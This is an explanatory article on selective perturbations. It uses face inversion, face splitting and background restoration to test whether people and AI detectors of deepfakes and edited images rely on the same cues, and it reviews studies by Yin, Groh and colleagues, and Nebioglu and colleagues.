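# Selective perturbations: testing whether people and AI models judge by the same cues

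## What a selective perturbation is and what it can show

A selective perturbation is a change to a picture, a recording or a text that removes one kind of evidence and leaves the rest usable. Psychologists have long turned faces upside down or cut them in half to learn how people recognise them. Researchers now make similar changes to compare people with AI models. The comparison is relevant to how far a person who checks a model's work can vouch for it.

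Suppose a model sorts videos into genuine ones and deepfakes, which are videos that a neural network has manipulated, for instance by swapping one person's face for another's. A reviewer does a spot-check, looking at a sample of the model's judgments to decide whether to trust the rest, and agrees with the model on 95 of 100 videos. But the reviewer may have relied on oddly moving mouths, while the model relied on a faint pattern of noise left by the editing software. In this sample, the two cues nearly always occur together. Once forgers switch to software that leaves no such pattern, the model will start to pass fakes as genuine, a failure the reviewer could not have predicted from the spot-check.

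The worry has some support. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, found that ordinary people and the leading detection model of the time were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. In a later comparison, *Is this real?*, a neural network did very well on still images of faces, while people scored no better than chance. On videos, people beat the FaceForensics algorithm. The researchers inferred that people and machines work by rather different mechanisms. That may well be right, but the evidence each relied on can't be determined from accuracy scores alone, only by altering the input.

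A perceiver is the person or model making a judgment. A cue is a property of the input, such as outline, texture or fine detail, that a perceiver can use to make that judgment. A selective perturbation is a change meant to remove or disrupt one cue, or one kind of processing, while leaving the rest usable. The drop is a perceiver's performance on unaltered inputs minus its performance on perturbed ones. For example, a reviewer who gets 90% of videos right as filmed and 70% right after blurring shows a drop of 20 percentage points.

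A perturbation can do more than it is meant to. Blurring a video removes fine detail, but it also makes the video strange and generally harder to watch, and a raw drop in performance combines all of these effects. Experimenters therefore want a control, usually the same change made to material where the cue should matter less. Research on human face recognition shows how important this control is.

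### What turning a face upside down does to people

Yin (1969), in *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, showed 26 volunteers series of forty pictures, three seconds each, and then asked them to pick the picture they had already seen from each of 24 pairs. The pictures were of faces, houses, aeroplanes and stick figures in motion. In some series all the pictures were upright, at both study and test, and in others they were all upside down. Each kind of picture appeared in twelve test pairs, so a person who guessed would make about six errors on each kind.

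| Material | Mean errors, upright | Mean errors, inverted | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.89 | 4.35 | 29 |
| Houses | 2.23 | 3.42 | 10 |
| Stick figures | 2.35 | 3.27 | 8 |
| Aeroplanes | 3.65 | 3.85 | 2 |

Inversion made everything somewhat harder, and faces very much harder. Upright faces were the easiest material, so they also had the most room to get worse. To test whether this explained the larger effect, Yin compared line drawings of faces with drawings of faceless figures in period costume. The costumes were easier than the faces in both orientations, yet inversion raised errors on faces from 1.35 to 2.69 out of nine, and on costumes only from 0.48 to 0.78. The comparison is not entirely clean because the costume scores were close to perfect, but it does show that inversion can affect faces more even when they are not the easiest material.

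Most psychologists explain the result by holistic face processing, the human tendency to perceive an upright face as a whole rather than part by part. Yin's volunteers described something similar. They looked for a distinguishing feature in most pictures, but with upright faces they often tried to keep a general impression, and none reported managing that with an inverted face. What makes faces special is less settled. Diamond and Carey (1986) showed in *Why Faces Are and Are Not Special* that inversion can impair recognition of other material as badly, and they found an inversion effect for pictures of dogs among dog experts. Inversion may disrupt a skill that people develop through long practice at telling similar things apart.

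More direct evidence for holistic processing comes from faces cut in half. In *Configurational Information in Face Perception* (1987), Young, Hellawell and Hay joined the top half of one familiar face to the bottom half of another. When the halves lined up, viewers saw an unfamiliar person and had trouble identifying the two people in the picture. This difficulty disappeared when the picture was upside down. Murphy, Gray and Cook (2017) explain in their review of later work, *The Composite Face Illusion*, that misaligning the halves also greatly reduces the difficulty.

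So misalignment helps people here, and the drop is negative. The two halves belong to different people, and seeing them as one face makes the task harder. With a single real face, whose halves belong together, one would expect misalignment to hurt. The same disruption can raise or lower a score, depending on whether the disrupted process helps with the task.

Even this test needs a control, because a viewer who attends to the whole picture will be distracted by the irrelevant half whether or not they see the two halves as one face. In *Importance of the Inverted Control in Measuring Holistic Face Processing*, McKone, Aimola Davies and colleagues (2013) ran five experiments on the composite task and found that inverted faces sometimes produced large effects, even though people don't perceive them holistically. They advise always testing inverted faces too, and treating an upright effect as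 a pure measure of holistic processing only if the inverted faces show no effect.

Covering the eyes is less selective than inverting the face. Both interfere with seeing the face as a whole, but covering the eyes also removes part of it, so a drop in performance has at least two possible causes.

The Thatcher illusion vividly shows what inversion can hide. Thompson (1980), in *Margaret Thatcher*, turned the eyes and mouth upside down in a photograph of an upright face. The result looks grotesque, but most viewers see little wrong with it when the whole picture is upside down. Johnston, Baker and Stone (2014), in *Thatcher's Britain*, found strong effects of the same kind with pictures of other things, as long as they had a familiar layout and a usual way up.

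### Four possible outcomes

When a person and a model receive the same perturbed inputs, the performance of each may drop or hold steady. That gives four possible outcomes, each with a tempting interpretation.

| Person | Model | What it suggests at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Drops | Drops | Both rely on the disrupted cue |
| Holds | Holds | Neither needs it |
| Drops | Holds | The person relies on it and the model gets by on something else |
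| Holds | Drops | The model relies on something the person can do without |

A study of birds illustrates the third row, since the logic is the same whatever the second perceiver is. Brecht, Wagener and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the face inversion effect in crows and humans*, trained two carrion crows to match pictures on a touch screen and then tested twenty people on the same pictures. One crow, Hugo, scored 86.9% on upright crow faces and 82.6% on inverted ones, a drop of 4.3 points. His score dropped by 5.4 points on pictures of fish, the control. It dropped by 4.2 points on human faces and 9.0 on house interiors. Inversion therefore lowered his scores, but no more for faces than for the other pictures. The other crow showed no face-specific effect either, but the people did. Two birds are a small sample, and people and crows did not take quite the same test, because the experimenters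 had to give people shorter viewing times to prevent near-perfect scores.

The first row is the easiest to read too much into. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that image-recognition networks trained to identify faces lost more accuracy on inverted faces than on inverted cups, much as people do with faces and objects. But the main face network they studied mistook most of the inverted faces for cups, which people don't do. Inversion reduced accuracy for both people and the network, but their errors were at least partly different.

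A perceiver whose performance holds steady when a cue is removed may still have relied on that cue until then and switched to another that worked just as well. When the model's performance drops but people's does not, the reason may be that the model's training included nothing like the altered inputs, regardless of which cue it normally uses.

### Single and double dissociation

A dissociation occurs when a perturbation lowers one perceiver's performance but changes the other's much less or not at all. The third and fourth rows of the table are dissociations. The term comes from the study of brain-injured patients, as does the warning that a single dissociation establishes little.

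The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber set out the problem in 1955, in an argument that Davies reconstructs in *Double Dissociation*. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, can impair a patient's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. The temporal lobes may serve vision and not touch, or they may serve both, with vision more easily impaired. To help decide between these explanations, Teuber proposed also looking for damage elsewhere in the brain that impairs touch and spares vision. That second case would be hard to explain if vision were merely more easily impaired. He called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

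Two patients with memory disorders became a standard example. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient known as HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, though he could still repeat six digits in order. KF, who had suffered a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material at a normal rate. The dominant theory of the 1960s held that memories pass through short-term storage to reach long-term storage. HM's case fitted this theory well enough, but KF's contradicted it. Tim Shallice, who later studied KF, at first told his colleague Elizabeth Warrington that such a patient was "theoretically impossible".

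In studies of people and models, researchers damage the input instead of the brain. A double dissociation then consists of two perturbations, one that harms only people's performance and another that harms only the model's. Suppose that splitting faces down the middle makes people worse at judging deepfakes but doesn't affect a model. People might just be worse at coping with odd-looking videos of any kind. If a faint filter that people can't see then ruins the model's accuracy but doesn't affect theirs, that general weakness no longer explains both results, and the better explanation is that people and the model use different cues. This is still an inference to the best explanation, as Davies stresses of the neurological cases, and other explanations may remain possible.

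### Information present, usable and used

It is easy to take a drop in performance as the answer to a question it doesn't address, because three different questions are involved. The first is whether the input contains enough information for a correct judgment, which depends only on the input. The second is whether a particular perceiver can extract that information, which depends on the perceiver's abilities. The third, which is usually the one that matters for a spot-check, is whether the perceiver relies on that information with ordinary inputs, when other cues are also available.

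Inversion separates the first of these from the second. Turning a photograph upside down preserves all the information that distinguishes one face from another, but people are worse at using it. Sekuler, Gaspar and colleagues (2004) measured how much worse in *Inversion Leads to Quantitative, Not Qualitative, Changes in Face Processing*. Their seven observers saw one of two faces under random visual noise and had to say which it was. To get 71% right, they needed 53% more contrast when the faces were upside down.

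The noise also helped the researchers work out which pixels swayed each observer's answers, because it differed from trial to trial and sometimes happened to make one face resemble the other. Over about ten thousand trials per condition, the region around the eyes and eyebrows, an eighth of the image, contained about three quarters of those pixels for both upright (75.4%) and inverted faces (76.8%). But observers were more efficient with upright faces. The match between their pattern of influential pixels and that of an ideal observer, who makes the best possible use of every pixel, was on average 1.72 times higher. Sekuler and colleagues concluded that inversion makes people worse at the same process rather than switching them to another one.

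Rossion (2008), in *Picture-plane inversion leads to qualitative changes of face perception*, rejects that conclusion and holds that inversion disrupts the ability to see several features at once. The experiment can't settle the matter, partly because each observer had only two faces to tell apart in any one condition, the faces differed most around the eyes, and the observers had thousands of trials in which to discover this. It shows that people can tell faces apart by the eyes under such conditions, but not how they recognise a colleague in a corridor.

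The same gap appears in Yin's data. People got about 64% of the inverted faces right, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they can still use something in an upside-down face, perhaps a single feature. This doesn't show that they rely on single features when the face is upright.

Cognitive scientists have an older, similar distinction between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines competence as the internal knowledge that underlies a capacity, and performance as the observable behaviour of a system exercising it. A perceiver can have the competence and still perform badly for an incidental reason. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applies the distinction to differences between people and machines, some of which reflect deep disparities in capacity and some of which are superficial.

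Testing whether a perceiver can use a cue requires a different experiment from testing whether the perceiver does use it. In the first, the experimenter removes everything except the cue and checks whether the perceiver still succeeds. In the second, the experimenter removes only that cue and checks whether performance drops, though a backup cue can hide the drop. For example, the reviewer of the hundred videos might well learn to see the software's noise pattern once a colleague pointed it out. The pattern would then be usable for the reviewer, but this would not show that it had played any part in the ninety-five agreements.

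## Deepfake videos turned upside down, split or with the eyes covered

Groh and colleagues applied the disruptions that psychologists use on photographs of faces to deepfake videos. They turned videos upside down, split the faces or covered the eyes, then compared the effect on people with the effect on the leading detector of 2020. In their abstract they write that the changes hindered people "while mostly not affecting the model's performance", and they suggest that people's specialised way of processing faces helps them spot fakes. There is strong evidence that the changes hindered people but only weak evidence that they hindered the detector less, and turning videos upside down hindered the detector more than it hindered people.

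Groh and colleagues published the study in *PNAS* in January 2022. The abstract has the same number of participants, 15,016, and the same wording of this result as their October 2021 preprint, which contains the detailed figures.

### The two experiments

In the first experiment, 5,524 visitors to a public website saw pairs of ten-second videos, a genuine one next to a deepfake made from it, and picked the fake. Of those who saw at least ten pairs, 82% outscored the leading detector, whose score was 65%. This comparison is poor because the detector was tested on different videos and had to judge them one at a time. The researchers had also chosen the 56 pairs from fakes that fooled another detector, which they had built. Turning a pair upside down lowered people's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, which is a more useful result than the comparison with the detector.

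In the second experiment, 9,492 participants saw one video at a time and rated it on a slider from fully confident that it was a deepfake to fully confident that it was not. The researchers recruited and paid 304 of them, a sample representative of the United States, and the other 9,188 found the website by themselves. The 50 main test videos, half of them fake, were chosen at random from 4,000 that the organisers of a detection contest had held back for the final scoring. They showed unknown actors saying uncontroversial things, so viewers could not rely on what they knew about the speaker. The website showed the video unaltered half the time. Otherwise it was equally likely to turn the video upside down, move the top half of the face out of line with the bottom half, or cover the eyes with a thin black strip.

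Participants knew that half the videos were fake, which probably helped them. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), people who watched videos without knowing to look for deepfakes scored 51%, compared with 66% for the recruited participants here.

The detector had won the Deepfake Detection Challenge against 2,115 other entries. It finds faces in a sample of still frames and passes them to an image-recognition network, so it judges a video without following how the face moves. Its developers trained it on both ordinary and altered pictures. One of their techniques was based on GridMask, which blanks out patches of a training picture, and this matters for interpreting the black strip.

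The detector was right about 40 of the 50 unaltered videos, or 80%. It was right about only 65% of all 4,000 videos, so this sample happened to be easier for it. Individual people were right less often than the detector on the 50 videos. Recruited participants were right in 66% of attempts and visitors in 69%. The claim that people and the detector were similarly accurate holds for crowds. When the researchers averaged each group's answers to each video, the recruited crowd was right about 76% of videos and the visitors about 80%.

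The recruited crowd and the detector mostly erred on different videos, but no more so than expected by chance. Of the 50 videos, the crowd got 12 wrong, and the detector was wrong or undecided on 10. Only two videos were on both lists, one extremely blurry and the other filmed from a low angle with glare on the actress's glasses. If the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 12 × 10 / 50, or 2.4 videos. *Deepfake detection* (2020) had earlier found a sharper contrast, with two detectors trained on other collections of videos struggling with the deepfakes that people found easiest.

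### How much each alteration cost

The score in this experiment takes confidence into account. Someone who is 82% confident that a video is fake scores 82 if it is fake and 18 if it is genuine. The researchers scored the detector's probabilities in the same way. The table gives the drop in average score (negative if the score rose), with standard errors in brackets, for the 229 recruited participants and 7,563 visitors in the analysis.

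| | Recruited participants | Visitors | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on unaltered videos | 65.5 | 67.9 | 81.3 |
| Drop, upside down | 4.3 (1.4) | 5.3 (0.4) | 12.1 (4.2) |
| Drop, face misaligned | 6.1 (1.6) | 7.0 (0.5) | −1.1 (4.2) |
| Drop, eyes covered | 4.4 (1.5) | 4.0 (0.4) | 0.3 (4.2) |

All three alterations lowered scores in both groups by more than chance would explain. (The preprint's text gives the recruited participants' drop on misaligned faces as 6.3, but its table gives 6.1.) The results are similar when answers are scored as right or wrong instead of by confidence. When undecided answers are excluded, recruited participants correctly judged 67% of unaltered videos, 62% of inverted ones, 60% of misaligned ones and 63% of those with the eyes covered.

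The largest drop in the table is the detector's on upside-down videos, more than twice that of either group of people. This may be partly because the detector started higher, but it also lost a larger share of its margin over guessing (39%, compared with 28% to 30% for people). "Mostly not affecting" is fair as a count, since two of the three alterations had no significant effect on the detector, but it can obscure that inversion, the best-known disruption of human face processing, seems to have hurt the detector more than people.

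At least one later paper, *Deepfake Detection in Super-Recognizers and Police Officers* (Ramon, Vowels and Groh, 2024), misreports the result. It says the original study showed that disruptions, "notably stimulus inversion", lowered human but not model performance. Groh was also the lead author of the original study.

The detector may have done worse on inverted faces because its training contained few of them. It probably doesn't process faces holistically as people do, since misaligning the halves of a face didn't measurably hurt its performance. The component that finds faces in a frame may also have done badly on inverted ones, before the detector judged anything. The published scores don't separate finding faces from judging them.

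Training may also explain the detector's success with covered eyes. A network trained on pictures with missing patches has learned to classify faces with parts hidden, so the strip over the eyes would be much closer to what the detector was trained on than to what people usually see. Groh and colleagues suggest that the detector's robustness to misalignment and eye covering may be a flaw, a sign that it was fitted too closely to its training data.

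### What the drops say about people

Among the recruited participants, inversion lowered scores by 9.1 points on genuine videos and had no measurable effect on fakes. So they became more inclined to think that a genuine video was fake, perhaps because everything looks a little wrong upside down. A writing task unrelated to faces produced a similar pattern. Before judging the videos, some participants, chosen at random, wrote about things that made them angry. They scored 5.2 points lower than the others on genuine videos and about the same on fakes. Inversion may therefore have worked partly by making people more suspicious, not only by disrupting how they see faces.

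Misalignment and eye covering look more like a loss of evidence. Misalignment lowered the recruited participants' scores on fakes by 7.7 points and eye covering lowered them by 6.3, while the smaller drops on genuine videos were not statistically significant. Among the visitors, a far larger group, all three alterations lowered scores on both kinds of video. Inversion still lowered scores more on genuine videos (8.0 points, against 2.7 on fakes), and misalignment lowered them more on fakes (8.4 points, against 5.6 on genuine videos).

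The study lacks a control like Yin's, such as manipulated videos of hands or cars shown both upright and upside down. Without one, a drop of 4 or 5 points could reflect the general difficulty of watching an upside-down video.

The effects also varied from video to video. Around a thousand visitors saw each video, enough to analyse each one separately. Inversion and eye covering each significantly lowered scores on 22 of the 50 videos, and misalignment did so on 14. On 21 videos, none of the three significantly lowered scores. People seem to need whatever the alterations disrupt much more for some videos than for others.

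The most striking single case is a deepfake of Vladimir Putin, which was not among the main 50. Misaligning his face lowered scores on it by 20.7 points. The researchers suspect that people judged such videos partly by the voice, the language and whether a leader would say such a thing. Splitting the face changes none of these, so people must also have been using something in the face.

### Did people and the detector really differ?

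For each alteration, Groh and colleagues tested separately whether people's drop in accuracy and the detector's differed from zero. They did not test whether the two drops differed from each other, and showing a dissociation requires that test. One drop can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The published table allows a rough version of the missing test, though this can't replace an analysis of the original data. The test subtracts the detector's drop from people's and divides the result by the combined standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For misalignment and the recruited participants, the difference is 6.1 − (−1.1) = 7.2 points, and the combined standard error is √(1.6² + 4.2²), or about 4.5. The difference is therefore 1.6 standard errors, below the 2 or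 so usually required for significance.

| | Recruited participants minus detector | In standard errors | Visitors minus detector | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside down | −7.8 | −1.8 | −6.8 | −1.6 |
| Face misaligned | 7.2 | 1.6 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Eyes covered | 4.1 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

None of the differences reaches 2. Those for misalignment and inversion come close enough to be suggestive, though in opposite directions, while the difference for eye covering is far below 2.

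The comparison is weakest on the detector's side. Thousands of people gave tens of thousands of answers, but the detector always gives the same answer for the same video, so it could provide only 50 scores per condition. Its drop of 0.3 points with the eyes covered is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8.5 points to a gain of about 8, a range that includes the human drop of 4 points.

The same problem affects the study's results on skin colour. On the 12 videos that included a person with dark skin, people's accuracy was 8.8 points lower and the detector's was 11.8 points lower. Only the human result was statistically significant, but the detector's estimated gap was larger, so it would be odd to conclude that skin colour affected people but not the detector.

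The rough calculation could err in either direction, because the researchers analysed people and the detector differently. The human analysis gives each video its own baseline, so it compares altered and unaltered versions of the same video. The detector's analysis seems to treat its four sets of 50 scores as if they came from unrelated videos. If the same videos tend to be easy for the detector in every version, matching them up would reduce its standard error and might turn the suggestive differences into clear ones. But the human standard errors account only for variation between people, not between videos. Since the alterations mattered much more for some videos than for others, another 50 could give rather different drops. Running altered videos through the detector takes little effort, so the researchers could easily have used several hundred.

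### What people did with the detector's verdict

In the second experiment, after participants gave their first answer on a video, the website showed them the detector's estimate of the chance that it was a deepfake and let them move the slider again. They changed their answer in 24% of trials, and in 12% of trials the change reversed their verdict. Recruited participants' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. The average of their revised answers also outperformed both the average of their original answers and the detector alone, at every trade-off between missed fakes and false alarms.

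But the help depended on the detector being right. People's accuracy improved by an average of 10.4% on the 40 videos where it was right, and fell by an average of 2.7% on the ten where it was wrong or undecided. Accuracy fell on eight of those ten, and the largest drop, 18%, was on a very blurry deepfake that the detector rated as probably genuine.

Participants' accuracy fell more on the deepfakes of political leaders, which the researchers analysed separately from the main 50. The detector gave the Kim Jong-un deepfake a 2% chance of being fake and the Putin deepfake an 8% chance. The share of participants who recognised the Kim video as a deepfake fell from 56% to 34%, and for the Putin video it fell from 70% to 55%.

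Unlike the rest, these videos altered the lips to match new speech. The detector had been trained on face swaps, which may be why it was wrong with such high confidence. Many participants had better evidence than the detector, such as how unlikely Kim or Putin would be to speak English, but some still deferred to the number it displayed. Participants typically spent 22 seconds on their first answer and 3 seconds deciding whether to revise it.

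Two videos are too few to say how often this would happen. The result is still worrying for anyone who uses people to catch a model's mistakes, because these participants had committed to an answer before they saw the model's.

### Newer detectors

The 2020 detector is long out of date, but newer ones haven't made the comparison with people simpler. Machines are now clearly ahead on still pictures of faces. The best algorithm in *Is this real?*, where people could do no better than guess, reached 97%, according to the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026). On videos, the result depends heavily on the footage.

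*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors on two collections of a thousand videos each. One was DF40, a standard benchmark with well-lit faces that mostly look at the camera. For the other, CharadesDF, the researchers asked volunteers to film themselves at home doing everyday things, such as drinking coffee or opening a closet, then used publicly available software to swap the faces in half of the videos.

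| Accuracy | DF40 | CharadesDF |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people, average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Individual detectors, average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

The averages for individual detectors cover 32 designs, most of them trained three times on different data, and results varied widely on DF40. The averages reflect a typical detector from the research literature rather than the best one a company could deploy. The detectors did strikingly badly on home videos, even when combined. Adding them to the human crowd improved accuracy by 5 points on DF40 but did not improve it on CharadesDF.

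This complicates a suggestion by Groh and colleagues that their detector might pick up fine details that people ignore. They based it on grainy, blurry or dark videos, where the detector did slightly better than the recruited crowd, getting 10 out of 14 right against 8. The crowd of visitors also got 10. In the newer study, people had the advantage when the footage was poor. Poor footage may hide the traces a detector needs, or it may just differ from the footage the detector was trained on, and comparing two collections of videos can't distinguish between those explanations.

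Postiglione and colleagues also report that people and detectors fail on different videos. They found no videos on which people's combined judgment and the detectors' combined judgment were both confidently wrong. But on CharadesDF each was confidently wrong on only about 1% of videos. If the errors were unrelated, one would expect about 0.1 shared errors in a test of a thousand videos, so finding none was very likely. The direction of the mistakes is better evidence of a difference, since people mostly took fakes for genuine videos and detectors mostly took genuine videos for fakes.

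Some detectors may judge more like people than others. In *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026), a model that used measurements of facial movement agreed with human observers somewhat more than chance on 40 test videos, with a correlation of 0.33 (0 means no relation and 1 complete agreement). The correlation fell to zero when the researchers used predicted instead of actual human judgments for a larger set of 94 videos. The resemblance is therefore tentative, although it makes sense that a model built on movement would judge more like people than one that uses still frames.

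### Are people who are good with faces good at spotting fakes?

If specialised face processing helps people spot deepfakes, super-recognisers should be especially good at it. These are people who score far above average on tests of remembering faces and matching photographs of the same person.

Ramon and colleagues gave the two tests from the original study to super-recognisers and Berlin police officers. The paired test had 193 participants, including 106 super-recognisers, and the single-video test had 132, including 68 super-recognisers. They compared the super-recognisers with everyone else, including the participants in the original study, and checked whether officers who scored higher on a separate police test of face recognition were better at detecting deepfakes. They found no link between face recognition and deepfake detection.

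That counts against the explanation Groh and colleagues prefer, though not decisively. Telling many people apart is a different task from noticing that something is wrong with one face, and holistic processing might help with the second without being what makes someone a super-recogniser.

Results differ for still pictures of wholly synthetic faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), super-recognisers correctly identified 41% of the fakes made by StyleGAN3, a face-generating network. Two groups of ordinary participants identified about 30%, so all three groups took most of the fakes for real people. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 36 super-recognisers and 89 others, for which the researchers had screened out faces with obvious flaws.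 The super-recognisers' advantage was also small in this test, with an average score of 57.3% compared with 50.7% for the others, according to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*.

To find out what super-recognisers notice, Gray and colleagues trained new groups of participants for about five minutes to look for rendering errors, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. After the training, super-recognisers scored 64% and typical participants 51%, according to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*. Both groups improved by a similar amount. If super-recognisers did better because they already spotted such errors, the training should have helped them less. The researchers infer that super-recognisers use some other cue, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

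One candidate is the overall look of a face. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught people to attend to six general qualities instead of looking for errors. AI-generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive, according to Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*. Trainees spend about half an hour looking at faces labelled as human or AI and rating each on the six qualities, according to The Martlet, a student newspaper at the University of Victoria in Canada. They are not told how to use the ratings.

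All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training, and average accuracy nearly doubled. A control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the explanation. MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that a Canadian team then repeated the training online and found that accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent.

Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at about half or less, so the participants had probably been doing no better than guessing, and perhaps worse. Dawel's explanation, in the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), is that untrained people often take symmetry, good proportions and attractiveness as signs that a face is human. If so, they were already using the right cues but drawing the wrong conclusion from them. Removing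 those cues, for example by making the synthetic faces less symmetrical, might then have made untrained people more accurate and trained people less accurate.

The training does not clearly support Groh and colleagues, although both studies emphasise the face as a whole. People can judge symmetry and attractiveness deliberately, whereas holistic processing happens automatically when they see an upright face. The materials also differ, since a StyleGAN portrait shows a person who doesn't exist, while the deepfakes in the contest put a new face on a real actor in motion. Dawel and colleagues have shown that people can learn to use the overall look of StyleGAN faces, but as of July 2026 they had not yet tested whether the skill carries over to faces from other generators.

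## AI-image detectors tested with the original background put back

Groh and colleagues disrupted what people rely on when they look at a face. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, instead removed a trace that is mostly too faint for people to see and left the AI-generated part of each picture in place. Most of the best detectors then stopped working.

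The pictures were photographs in which a model had replaced one region with generated content (inpainting). The researchers copied the original pixels back everywhere outside that region, a step they call inpainting exchange. This leaves the generated content unchanged, so a detector that recognises such content should do equally well on both versions. Some ordinary editing programs also keep the original pixels outside the edited region, so the result matters for everyday pictures too.

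### Why editing one region changes the whole picture

Most current inpainting models work on a compressed version of the photograph. An encoder turns the whole photograph into a much smaller set of numbers, the model fills in the chosen region, and a decoder turns the result back into a full-size picture. The encoder and decoder together are called an autoencoder. Because the decoder redraws the whole picture, changing only a person's nose also slightly changes the sky in the background.

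The main loss is fine noise. A photograph x combines a scene with grain from the camera's sensor, and the compressed version z has room for the scene but hardly any for the grain. A decoder trained to minimise squared error does best by producing the average of all the photographs that would compress to the same z, and averaging cancels out the grain. In symbols, the variation among photographs splits into two parts:

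Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

The decoder can reproduce the first part but not the second, which contains nearly all the grain. This argument is only approximate because developers also train modern autoencoders for goals other than squared error, but measurements support it. Passing real photographs through the autoencoder, without generating anything, reproduced 97% of the change in the background's fine-scale statistics.

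Some developers had used this trace on purpose. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) describes a detector trained to tell real photographs from the same photographs passed through an autoencoder, since fully generated pictures go through the same decoder. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) found that such detectors work for generators that share the autoencoder but perform poorly on others. The trace is a reasonable cue for a wholly synthetic picture, but in an edited photograph it shows only that software has redrawn the picture, not which part is fake.

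### How far the detectors fell

The test used 30,000 photographs of faces, streets, rooms and everyday scenes, each in three versions: real, edited, and edited with the original background restored. Half the edits covered less than about 4% of the picture. The researchers saved all three versions in the same file format so that detectors couldn't use the format to tell them apart. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of fake product-review photographs that had mostly learned to distinguish file formats. It scored 0.9999 out of 1 on a held-out test, but 0.73 after they converted the fakes to the format of the real photographs.

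Nebioglu and colleagues tested 14 published detectors on the full collection and two commercial services, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, on 1,000 images each. The table shows eight of the 16. Accuracy is measured on equal numbers of real and edited pictures, and the hit rate is the share of edited pictures that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Accuracy, standard edit | Accuracy, background restored | Hit rate, standard edit | Hit rate, background restored |
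|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% | 38.1% |
| SPAI | 66.1% | 54.2% | 74.4% | 50.6% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |

The two services' 55% accuracy overstates how well they detected edits, because they still classified nearly all the real photographs correctly. Hive flagged 83% of the edited pictures before the original background was put back and 10% afterward. UnivFD's performance hardly dropped, but it had already been missing most of the edits.

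B-Free, which was designed to avoid such shortcuts, held up best. It still caught 99% of edits covering more than 40% of the picture. On edits covering 5% or less, its hit rate fell from 95% to 51%. That is still well above chance, although Nebioglu and colleagues describe it as chance. B-Free wrongly flags only about 3% of real photographs, so it would also flag about 3% of the edited ones if it couldn't tell the two apart. Its success with large edits fits an earlier finding in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) that detectors trained on many generators reliably catch medium and large edits.

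### A specific cue or general fragility

The detectors might have failed simply because this kind of picture was unfamiliar, so Nebioglu and colleagues compared the background swap with three ordinary kinds of damage: blur, a spot of light and JPEG compression.

| Accuracy | Standard edit | Blur | Light spot | JPEG | Background restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 54.8% |
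| Sightengine | 92.6% | 69.8% | 78.0% | 83.1% | 55.5% |
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 92.4% | 80.3% | 55.4% |
| SPAI | 66.1% | 71.2% | 55.3% | 69.9% | 54.2% |

Hive lost 37 points when the original background was restored, but at most 3 from ordinary damage such as blur and light spots. If detectors were simply fragile, the damage should have caused the larger loss, because restoring the background brings the picture closer to the original photograph.

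The comparison is less clear for the other detectors. SPAI did almost as badly with the light spot as with the restored background, and Sightengine lost 23 points when the images were blurred. Blur and JPEG compression also remove fine detail, so they may partly disturb the same trace.

Better evidence comes from recombining the parts of the pictures. The table shows how often Corvi2023 flagged each combination as fake.

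| Picture | Generated content | Redrawn background | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | No | No | 1% |
| Real photograph passed through the autoencoder | No | Yes | 91% |
| Edited picture with the original content put back | No | Yes | 88% |
| Standard edit | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Edit with the background restored | Yes | No | 11% |

The redrawn background accounts for nearly all the difference. Any confusion caused by mixing old and new pixels doesn't explain it, because the picture in the third row also mixes them. The background's effect was at least 36 times that of the generated content for Corvi2023, DDA and the two services, but only about twice as large for B-Free and SPAI.

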